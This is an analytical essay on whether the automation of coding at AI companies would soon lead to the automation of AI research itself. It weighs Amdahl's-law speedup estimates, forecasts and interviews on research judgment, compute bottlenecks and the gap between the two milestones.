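# Whether Automating Coding Would Soon Bring the Automation of AI Research

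## The two milestones and the work that lies between them

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable. It includes engineering, which is writing code, running it and maintaining the machines, and research, which is deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Until recently people did nearly all of both. Since 2025 AI systems have taken over much of the engineering at some leading companies. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its new code by May 2026. According to the article, people's remaining advantage is in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

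An AI that could both code and do AI research could design and train its own successor, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Some forecasters expect such an AI within months of the automation of coding, because automated coders would speed up the remaining work. Others expect it to take years or longer, because good research may depend on experience, judgment or computing power that faster coding does not supply.

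### From an idea to a training run

A company produces a new model in a long training run on a very large number of chips. It cannot try every idea at that size, so it starts small and works up. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, sketches a typical month. One big training run takes most of the computing power, or compute. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week. Between those runs, team members do miniature ones to find bugs in their code.

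Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics with less compute if it met easy problems before hard ones. It takes research judgment to come up with this idea and to decide that it deserves a week of work when a dozen other ideas are waiting. It also takes judgment to design the test, including what to compare and how small the models can be while still giving a meaningful answer. The next step is to write code that sorts the problems and feeds them to the model, and to check that the code works with a miniature run. A small run then trains one model on the sorted problems and another on the same problems in random order. Somebody has to watch both and step in when one crashes.

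Suppose the sorted version scores slightly higher. The order may have caused the gain, it may be due to chance, or the sorting may have accidentally dropped a batch of bad problems. The gain may also vanish in a model a hundred times larger. The researcher's judgment of these possibilities determines whether the idea gets a larger, more expensive test and, eventually, whether it is used to train the next model.

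| Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Propose the idea and rank it against others | Research judgment |
| Design the experiment | Research judgment |
| Write the code and debug it in miniature runs | Coding |
| Launch and monitor the small run | Coding and other engineering |
| Interpret the result | Research judgment |
| Decide whether to pay for a larger test | Research judgment |
| Adapt the code to the larger scale and run it | Coding and other engineering |
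| Decide whether the idea goes into the main training run | Research judgment |
| Build it into the main training run | Coding and other engineering |

Most ideas drop out along the way. According to *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of the AI 2027 scenario, practitioners have compared the process to alchemy, and some staff are known for picking experiments that succeed. The field calls this skill "research taste".

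The real work has many more parts than the nine rows show. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, running things, includes watching training runs, keeping clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It was especially careful to separate decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about when AI will be able to make them.

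There is no sharp border between coding and judgment. Anthropic says that a newcomer on its staff fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. All of that can be engineering, but the last job is almost entirely choosing goals. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not model taste as a separate skill, and treats early forms of taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. If that is right, an AI that masters ever larger coding projects is already part of the way to doing research.

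### What the milestones require

An automated coder is an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, gave a more precise definition in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If a present-day company had no human coders and spent 5% of its compute on the AI, its coding would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

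A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI R&D, including setting its direction, at least as well as the best human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

The gap is the time between reaching the first milestone and reaching the second. Each milestone depends on the weakest of the skills it requires, a point made in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online exchange about AI 2027. So an AI that writes nine tenths of a company's code is not yet an automated coder if people must still write the rest, and an AI with brilliant ideas is not yet a superhuman AI researcher if it cannot tell when experimental results are misleading.

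Forecasts from 2025 often use an older milestone, the "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it as an AI that a company could run, using 5% of its compute, as 30 agents for every human research engineer. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. This requires more speed and more agents than the automated coder milestone does. The tasks are those involved in carrying out experiments, "but not ideation/prioritization", meaning having ideas and ranking them, so an AI could meet the definition without ever proposing anything worth testing. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not make this a condition.

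The definitions therefore allow for a gap between the two milestones, but they do not settle how long it is or whether there is one at all. Coding is part of AI research, so it cannot be automated later than AI research as a whole, but the two could be automated at the same time if coding turned out to be the last skill that AI lacked.

### What instant coding would do for a researcher

The usual starting point for estimating the benefit of an automated coder is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. It gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process while the other parts stay as they were. If a fraction *f* of the time goes into the part that gets faster, and that part becomes *s* times faster, then

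overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A researcher might complete one experiment in a 40-hour week, spending 24 hours (60%) on coding and 16 on planning, discussion and reading results. If coding became instantaneous, each experiment would still take 16 hours, so the researcher would work at most 40/16 = 2.5 times faster, however much coding improved. Coding that is ten times faster already provides most of this gain, with a speedup of 2.17, and coding that is a hundred times faster gives 2.46.

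The ceiling rises only when AI takes over some of the other 16 hours. It is 5 with 80% of the work automated, 10 with 90%, and 100 with 99%. Automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few, which is one reason the step from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher matters so much. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, used the simple form 1/(1 − *f*) in its forecasting note. METR assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI R&D by January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2.

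Sixty per cent is only an illustration, though interviews with AI researchers give some support to a large figure. Epoch AI found in these interviews that forming hypotheses and planning are vital to a project but seem to take relatively little of its time. The researchers also thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024) reports the interviews in full. However, a short step can still delay everything after it, and a project takes time beyond the researcher's working hours. If each experiment also needs 40 hours on the chips, during which the researcher can do nothing useful for it, then coding takes 24 hours out of 80, and making it instantaneous speeds up the cycle by a factor of only 1.43.

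All these calculations assume that the pattern of work stays the same. The figure of 2.5 assumes that the researcher spends the 24 free hours on more experiments, each with the same 16 hours of thought as before. But once coding is automated, it may no longer be worth thinking for 16 hours before trying something. Suppose the researcher spends four hours on each experiment and runs ten a week. Even if each is only half as likely to turn up something useful, the week yields five times as many useful results as before, twice the gain calculated from Amdahl's law. Replacing some judgment with trial and error in this way requires ten times as many runs. Without more compute, each run would have to be a tenth of the size, and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models. If the company has only enough compute for one full-sized experiment a week, the researcher can use the free hours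 to improve its design and analysis but not to run a second.

Kokotajlo and Lifland try to put numbers on such changes. They suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster, and ask what a company would do differently:

- **It could concentrate its compute.** Today, giving the best team all of the experiment compute instead of a fifth might make that team only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would stand idle while its members wrote code. With instant code the team might go five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this freedom speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3.
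- **It could run smaller experiments** wherever the question allows, and shift effort towards research that needs little compute (1.2 to 2).
- **It could waste less.** Agents would look for bugs before each run, watch it through the night and stop it once the answer was clear (1.2 to 2).
- **It could run richer experiments** that test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations (1.1 to 1.5).

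Kokotajlo and Lifland also include a possible loss, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of a single AI would share their blind spots. Multiplying the factors gives about 5.8, and they settle on a fivefold speedup. By Amdahl's law alone, coding 100 times faster would speed up research fivefold only if coding filled about 81% of the research cycle. If it filled 60%, the speedup would be 2.46, so roughly half of the effect would have to come from working differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their result a guess, and the separate factors are no more certain. When they multiplied a longer list of such factors for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, thought it too high, and adopted 25 based on surveys.

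Steve Newman's post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes the scenario's reasoning about speedups. His objection is strongest for the stages AI doesn't speed up, since a process with many stages can go no faster than its slowest stage permits. In reply, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants one exception, which is that choosing experiments very well can make up for some slowness in running them. That exception helps an automated coder only a little, because the definition of an automated coder doesn't include skill at choosing experiments.

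### Faster staff and faster progress

Claims about AI "speeding up research" can refer to very different quantities. One is labour uplift, which is how many times faster staff work with AI than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

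Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a progress speedup threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of AI R&D must plausibly be the cause. Without the second condition, a company that sped up progress only by buying chips faster would appear to have automated its research.

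Staff can work four times faster while progress speeds up by much less, because they still wait for experiments and put some of their extra output into work that wouldn't have seemed worth doing before. New algorithms are also only one source of better models. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent progress to growth in training compute, and their fivefold figure applies only to the other half, which comes from better algorithms and data. If that half goes five times faster and compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress goes only three times faster.

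Conversely, a modest speedup in progress implies a large labour uplift. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which they stress is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

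Progress speedup is the relevant measure for the gap between the milestones, because the work left after coding is automated is AI progress like any other. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the length of the gap depends on how much automated coding speeds up AI R&D, how good AI's research judgment already is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that judgment improves afterward. Suppose the missing judgment would take four years to develop at the old pace. A steady fivefold speedup would cut the wait to under ten months, while a twofold one would cut it to two years. The size of the speedup would hardly matter if the first automated coder already chose experiments nearly as well as the best people. It would matter a great deal if better judgment required many large experiments, which are the part of the work that automated coding speeds up least.

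## The case that research automation would follow quickly

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project have both explained why AI might take over research soon after coding. Anthropic bases its argument on its experience of building models, while the AI Futures Project bases its argument on an account of how better AI speeds up AI progress. Between them, they rely on four premises: most AI research is engineering, research judgment is a skill like any other, faster coding speeds up the work that produces better judgment, and running many experiments can make up for choosing them badly. A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others.

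### Most of the work is engineering

Anthropic argues that sudden insights rarely advance AI. This is its reply to the objection that forecasts based on coding are doubtful because people still choose which problems to work on, and that choice matters most. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, staff scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic considers its Claude models excellent at this kind of work. On this view, the pace of large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon the results come back.

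Incremental work may also need less judgment because the next step is often obvious. If a larger training run becomes unstable, somebody has to stabilize it, and a stable run is good evidence that the fix worked. Somebody looking for a replacement for the Transformer has neither an obvious next step nor such a clear test of success.

Researchers' accounts of their work support the claim that engineering takes most of the time. In 2024 Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each, four of whom had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One needed about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Another said that people in AI who do no engineering are almost always managing people who do.

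All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents that could carry out experiments from a plain-language description and might do half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help.

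These forecasts are dated, since the researchers were judging models of GPT-4's generation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026, with almost three of the five years left. It can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two most optimistic researchers therefore came closest to predicting the pace of progress. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so all eight researchers have so far been right about which work AI would take over first.

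The interviews in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, are weaker evidence that progress comes mainly from engineering. Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, and one said that a badly chosen topic largely determines how the rest of the project goes. A poor decision made in an afternoon can waste months of coding. The time that automation would save also depends on the project. The researchers were asked about a sample task, replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and measuring the effect. One thought that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

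Anthropic's second reply to the objection is that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgment. Anthropic supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and that people concentrate on this while Claude does the rest. If the share were 5%, then by Amdahl's law each person could direct up to 20 times as much work as before, though people would still be setting the direction.

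### Judgment as an ordinary skill

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people are thinking, and solving linguistic riddles, all of which AI systems once did badly. It adds that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality.

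The comparison makes it less plausible that AI will never acquire judgment, but it doesn't show how long that will take. Relying on the capabilities that a company can measure is also a problem. Epoch AI warns that forecasters tend to extend trends in whatever is easiest to measure, and that the usual tests leave out much of research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear measure of success. Anthropic itself calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment that AI still lacks.

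The AI Futures Project tries to estimate how quickly judgment would improve. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, described the method in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. The group surveys people about how much better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one. It then looks at how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields. If AI usually gets from the median to the top quickly, an automated coder with the research taste of a median researcher should soon match the best. Lifland acknowledges that both estimates are very uncertain, and the method works only if research taste resembles the skills in those other fields.

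Lifland also expects a shorter gap if the automated coder arrives early. That would mean fully automating coding had taken relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, which is a reason to expect the same of the remaining skills. The inference is weaker if coding turns out to be easy to automate for a reason that doesn't apply to research, for example because a program can check whether code works.

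Recent tests suggest that judgment consists of several skills, which may not improve together. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing and interpreting experiments on a problem it was given. But *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading political scientist. If these skills do improve at different rates, the slowest to improve would determine when a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

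### Faster coding and the production of judgment

If better training produces better judgment, then improving AI's judgment is part of AI R&D, and an automated coder would speed it up. The first AI 2027 forecast used this reasoning. According to the figures Lifland recalled on AXRP, human staff working without the new AI would have needed about three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A fivefold speedup would cut that to about seven months.

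The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes how companies might train this judgment. They would apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to the whole sequence from idea to code to experiment to result. This is difficult because outcomes are few and arrive long after the idea. Automated coding would shorten the wait and let a company collect more outcomes, but it would not shorten the time each experiment takes to run on the chips.

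Better judgment would then speed up research further. In the AI Futures Project's account, taste multiplies the value of experiments, so that

research effort = experiments run × research taste

An AI with twice the research taste gets twice as much out of the same chips. Coding can only increase the number of experiments, which computing power limits. Lifland told AXRP that, in the group's model, unlimited coding labour with today's taste might speed up research about 15 times, after which shortages of computing power and good ideas would prevent further gains. The group therefore expects that if AI progress becomes extremely fast, most of the acceleration will come from improving taste.

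Diminishing returns work against this feedback, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose the supply of chips stays fixed and each tenfold gain in AI software efficiency requires ten times as much accumulated research as the last. Progress then accelerates only if each tenfold gain makes AI's research taste more than ten times better. If taste gets only three times better, each tenfold gain takes longer than the one before.

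The gap between automating coding and automating AI research can be short even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, because the speedup only has to last until AI's judgment matches that of the best people. If the first automated coder is already close to that level, diminishing returns may have little time to slow progress.

### Many experiments in place of well-chosen ones

Suppose one idea in ten is worth a larger test. A researcher who can rule out the other nine without testing them needs only one small run, while an AI that can't tell the ideas apart needs about ten. Good judgment therefore saves runs, but that saves less money when each run is cheap. If most of the cost of a small run is the programmer's time, automating coding would make the extra runs affordable.

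Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former staff of leading AI companies, which support this picture of small runs. The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its computing power grew at the usual rate. The researchers noted that coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments, so a company with fast coding could test many more ideas at small scale. Most of them still said the main limit on overall progress would be the time experiments take to run.

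The researchers' estimates varied widely. In the table below, the overall pace is for the shortest period each researcher considered. The other two columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments were designed better, and if they were run at a smaller scale wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
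|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2–5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

Of the five researchers, the two who expected the fastest progress also expected the most from smaller experiments. One of the five doubted that small runs could replace large ones, because some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a company that tested it a thousand times on GPT-2 might wrongly drop it. Choosing the scale carefully would help, but that takes research judgment.

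The five also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that many people already choose well and that noise in the data limits further improvement. If so, AI would have less to catch up on. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so identifying them in advance would be very useful.

Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers suggest a limit on what automating coding alone could achieve. Forethought summarizes their estimates as a 2- to 20-fold speedup in progress from 900 times as much labour, with research skill included. If that is right, an automated coder without that skill should speed up progress by less. The answers do not measure the gap between automating coding and automating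 research, because the imagined copies can already do all of the research as well as the staff.

There is some evidence that trying many ideas does not yet replace choosing good ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that AI agents looking for a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Choosing well can also matter more when ideas are easier to carry out. Anthropic says that working with highly capable models has given its staff far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

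### Which premises a short gap needs

The claims that engineering dominates AI research and that faster coding speeds it up both support faster progress under human direction, but neither implies that people will stop setting the direction. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* accepts that nobody yet knows how to train research taste, but still predicts large gains from tools that write code, monitor experiments and find anomalies. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards AI doing most of the development while people continue to choose directions and judge results. It considers fully autonomous self-improvement plausible, but as a further step.

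Unless the first automated coder already has nearly all the research judgment it needs, the gap between automating coding and automating research will be short only if further training can supply the missing judgment and faster coding greatly speeds up that training. Anthropic concedes that great research judgment might instead require a new idea comparable to the Transformer. In that case, a company could automate all of its coding and still wait years for that idea.

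An AI with worse judgment than the best researchers could still replace them by trying vastly more ideas, if it had enough computing power and could tell which ideas had worked. Telling which ones worked is harder when few of them are good. Suppose a test detects every good idea but also passes 5% of the bad ones. If a fifth of 1,000 ideas are good, the test passes 200 good ideas and 40 bad ones. If only one in a hundred is good, it passes 10 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, and the AI needs judgment, or many more runs, to separate them.

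## The case that a long gap could remain, and the view in between

People who expect a long gap give different reasons. Some think research judgment is too hard to teach. Some think a shortage of chips for experiments would keep progress slow even if AI wrote perfect code. Others point out that AI R&D involves many kinds of work, and expect AI to be bad at some of them for years. Some of the best-known advocates had revised their arguments by the summer of 2026.

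### Judgment without an answer key

Companies train coding agents by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a test. No such test exists for the largest decisions in AI research. If a company does one very large training run every three months, it finds out only four times a year how its choices turned out. Each result also reflects hundreds of choices, so the company can't tell from a good model which of them helped.

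Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that reinforcement learning makes poor use of feedback even in mathematics. A model might attempt a problem a hundred times and get the right answer three times. Training then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well.

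The AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds that research has no single score to improve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that agents will do well at lowering one error rate, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He thinks researchers' contribution is still "intuition and managing complexity".

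Experiments outside AI research show a similar weakness. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco run by AI. The café's AI manager found an electricity supplier and supervised two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's manager handled daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy. This is weak evidence about research, because AI companies put far more effort into training models for AI research than for running shops, and most new cafés fail under human managers too. But if slow feedback were the obstacle, we would expect this pattern of competent routine work and little strategy.

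Karpathy has given up part of his case. In October 2025 he said that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before", which was one reason he expected slower progress. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT, and the agents kept trying to restore a standard component that he had left out on purpose. Two months later he tried newer agents and, as Wiblin recounts, said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he then let an agent work overnight on a training setup that he had tuned by hand for months, and it found improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should step aside wherever an objective measure exists, but he still found models weaker elsewhere, saying "Anything that feels softer is, like,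 worse." In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its core knowledge.

Patel has long doubted that AI could improve itself quickly, because he thinks progress depends on computing power and on human experts, whose judgment companies turn into training material. He debated this in August 2026 with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that knowing which training tasks to build has mattered more than hiring more experts. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. An input can be important even when it makes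 up a small share of spending, but the oil comparison doesn't show that AI can't learn to replace the experts.

Greenblatt and Patel came closer to agreeing on where judgment would be hardest to train. Patel worried that working out why a big training run has gone wrong depends on the taste of very few people. Greenblatt thought AI could learn much of this by practising on bugs that a company had planted in its own code, but agreed that AI might struggle most with choosing which large experiments to run, since a company gets only a few tries.

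Patel conceded afterwards that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that AI might make several years of progress in a single year *after* it had automated AI R&D. That doesn't settle how long automating AI R&D would take, and Greenblatt's own median date for that is 2031.

### Waiting for chips

Wiblin asks what would happen if Anthropic suddenly replaced its entire staff with AI. The company would have many more researchers with ideas to test, but no more chips to test them on. He notes that its research team has already grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress.

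Wiblin also reports an AI researcher's remark that some tasks which took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. In a loose sense that is a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet by Wiblin's account it has only kept progress roughly constant. The comparison overstates the tools' overall benefit, because it picks the tasks they helped with most. It also doesn't separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of the remaining problems getting harder, which Wiblin also mentions. Wiblin presents this as the pessimists' case and doesn't fully commit to it himself.

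Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, holds this view. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article on the reactions to Anthropic's account of its own automation, quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of self-improving AI. Anthropic accepts a similar point about compute. In its scenario of full automation, the pace of progress depends entirely on how much compute the AI systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently.

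Lambert mentions a smaller obstacle inside the companies, where research competes with paying customers for chips and people decide who gets them. An agent that improves one piece of code needs few chips, but an AI in charge of developing the next model would need billions of dollars' worth, and Lambert doubts that a company would give it that many.

### A job made of many jobs

Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025) that AI research involves many kinds of work, and that the hardest to automate will delay the rest. Besides running experiments, staff collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, try models out informally and test their safety. Newman expected the list to grow as models moved into fields such as law and business planning, where a company may need specialists to produce training data and judge the results.

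*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example in which AI R&D consists of 200 activities. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no better at the remaining 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. That speedup would still be enormous, but the company would still need some of its staff.

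Newman first used the argument to claim that progress would be disappointingly slow even after AI reached each milestone in the AI 2027 forecast. Greenblatt objected that the milestones already require AI to master even its weakest skill. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim and said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach. His argument is now about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive rather than how fast progress will be afterwards.

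The likely delay depends on whether the skills improve together. Suppose research needs twenty skills besides coding, and each has a 90% chance of being automated within two years of coding. If all twenty depend on the same general ability, the chance that they are all automated by then is also 90%. If the skills improve independently, the chance is 12%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects AI's coding and research skills to improve mostly together. He told Newman that a coding project that would take a person months has few intermediate results that a program can check, and that its goals are often vague. An AI that can finish such projects must already have learned to work without clear feedback. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would be close to a general human-level AI. If so, the gap between automating coding and automating AI research would be short, though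 partly because automating coding would take longer than it seems.

There is some evidence that models' abilities are uneven even within coding. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb used at METR that when a model completes a set of tasks half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle third but not with the last.

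In his 2025 follow-up, Newman asked for a full list of what goes into building a model, which Epoch AI's task list has since partly provided. His other main uncertainty was progress on "messy" tasks, which lack clear instructions or an easy test of success. As late as July 2026, Wiblin said that important messy tasks in AI R&D could easily lag behind coding "by many, many years".

### What would survive if one argument failed

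If next year's AI chose and interpreted experiments as well as the best researchers, the argument about judgment would be wrong. But the AI would still have to wait for chips, even after the company had no human researchers left, so progress might speed up only slightly.

A shortage of chips doesn't by itself prevent AI from replacing researchers, because the best human researchers would face the same shortage. It lengthens the gap only if AI still lacks some skill, because it slows the work of developing that skill. According to Newman's summary, the original AI 2027 forecast gave a 15% chance of no gap. Otherwise, it gave an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years for human staff to close the gap without AI help or extra compute. At the top of that range, the forecast's fivefold speedup would shorten the gap from ten years to two. If a chip shortage limited the speedup to 1.3 times, the gap would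 be almost eight years.

An AI with poor judgment could misread its results even if it had enough chips to run every experiment it thought of. An AI with both chips and good judgment might still depend on people for other work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an expert workshop report that Newman helped to write, gives running data centres as an example of work that might hold up progress after AI has automated coding and experiments.

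### People choose and AI does the rest

An intermediate view is that people will keep choosing research directions for years, with each person guiding far more work. Progress would speed up without AI replacing researchers. This is the second of three futures that Anthropic describes, in which "humans continue to set research directions and judge results". Anthropic gives no percentages, but says its evidence suggests that "we're likely heading into this scenario". It thinks a stall in AI capabilities is unlikely. *RSI Is the New AGI* takes this to mean that Anthropic considers the second future the most likely, though a company can enter that future and later move on to full self-improvement.

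Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's article, said in a comment on his newsletter, Import AI, that he is very confident AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering. He is less certain about its contributions at the frontier of science, for which he says there is little evidence.

Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would do the work of 100 or 1,000. By Amdahl's law, this requires directing and checking to take up at most 1% or 0.1% of the original work, respectively, unless people also get faster at those tasks. Anthropic supposes that setting direction takes up a single-digit percentage of the work, which would mostly be too large. Lambert is doubtful for a more practical reason. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but that only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and that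 few could think of 300 tasks a day.

Anthropic has already met one such limit. As Claude wrote more code, staff review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review proposed changes, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So AI is starting to take over review as well, which would raise that limit but leave people with less to do.

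Toner and colleagues describe how people could keep choosing research directions for years, even though faster progress should also improve AI's judgment sooner. In what they call the "expanding pie", each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. The history of programming offers some support. Karpathy points out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, freed programmers from low-level work to focus on more abstract problems. But AI might learn to do the more abstract work too, which compilers could never do.

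Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute. For example, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could attribute the difficulty to a lack of general intelligence, and the other could attribute it to the software around the model. Tests of the most advanced research skills may also show little progress until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them, and whether researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do.

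The gap will be short only if most of the answers in the short-gap column below hold. One essential skill that AI is slow to acquire would be enough to make it long, and a limited supply of chips would make it longer.

| Point in dispute | Short gap | Long gap | People keep choosing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has driven AI progress? | Mostly scale and engineering | Rare new ideas, to a large extent | Mostly engineering, in directions people chose |
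| Does training on checkable tasks teach research judgment? | Yes, or other training soon will | Very little | Enough to run experiments, but not to set direction |
| Must AI learn on the job to do research? | No, or it soon will | Yes, and that will take years | Perhaps, but people can fill in what it lacks |
| How much does automated coding speed up progress when chips are limited? | Several times | Only slightly | Substantially |
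| Do the other research skills arrive together? | Nearly | At least one lags by years | Most do, but choosing directions lags |
| Does automation keep creating work that only people can do? | No, or AI soon learns it | Possibly | Yes, unless judgment itself stays out of reach |

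## Whether AI progress came from scale and engineering or from new ideas

Anthropic's case that automated AI research would soon follow automated coding rests partly on the claim that AI advances mainly through engineering. The history of the field is one way to check that claim. If most past gains came from many small fixes, coding agents can produce more of them, but faster coding helps less if the gains came from a few rare ideas. And if a good idea's benefit is visible only in a very large model, the supply of chips limits how soon anyone can discover it, however quickly AI writes the code.

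### Measuring progress in saved computing power

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the compute that an older and a newer method need to reach the same performance:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

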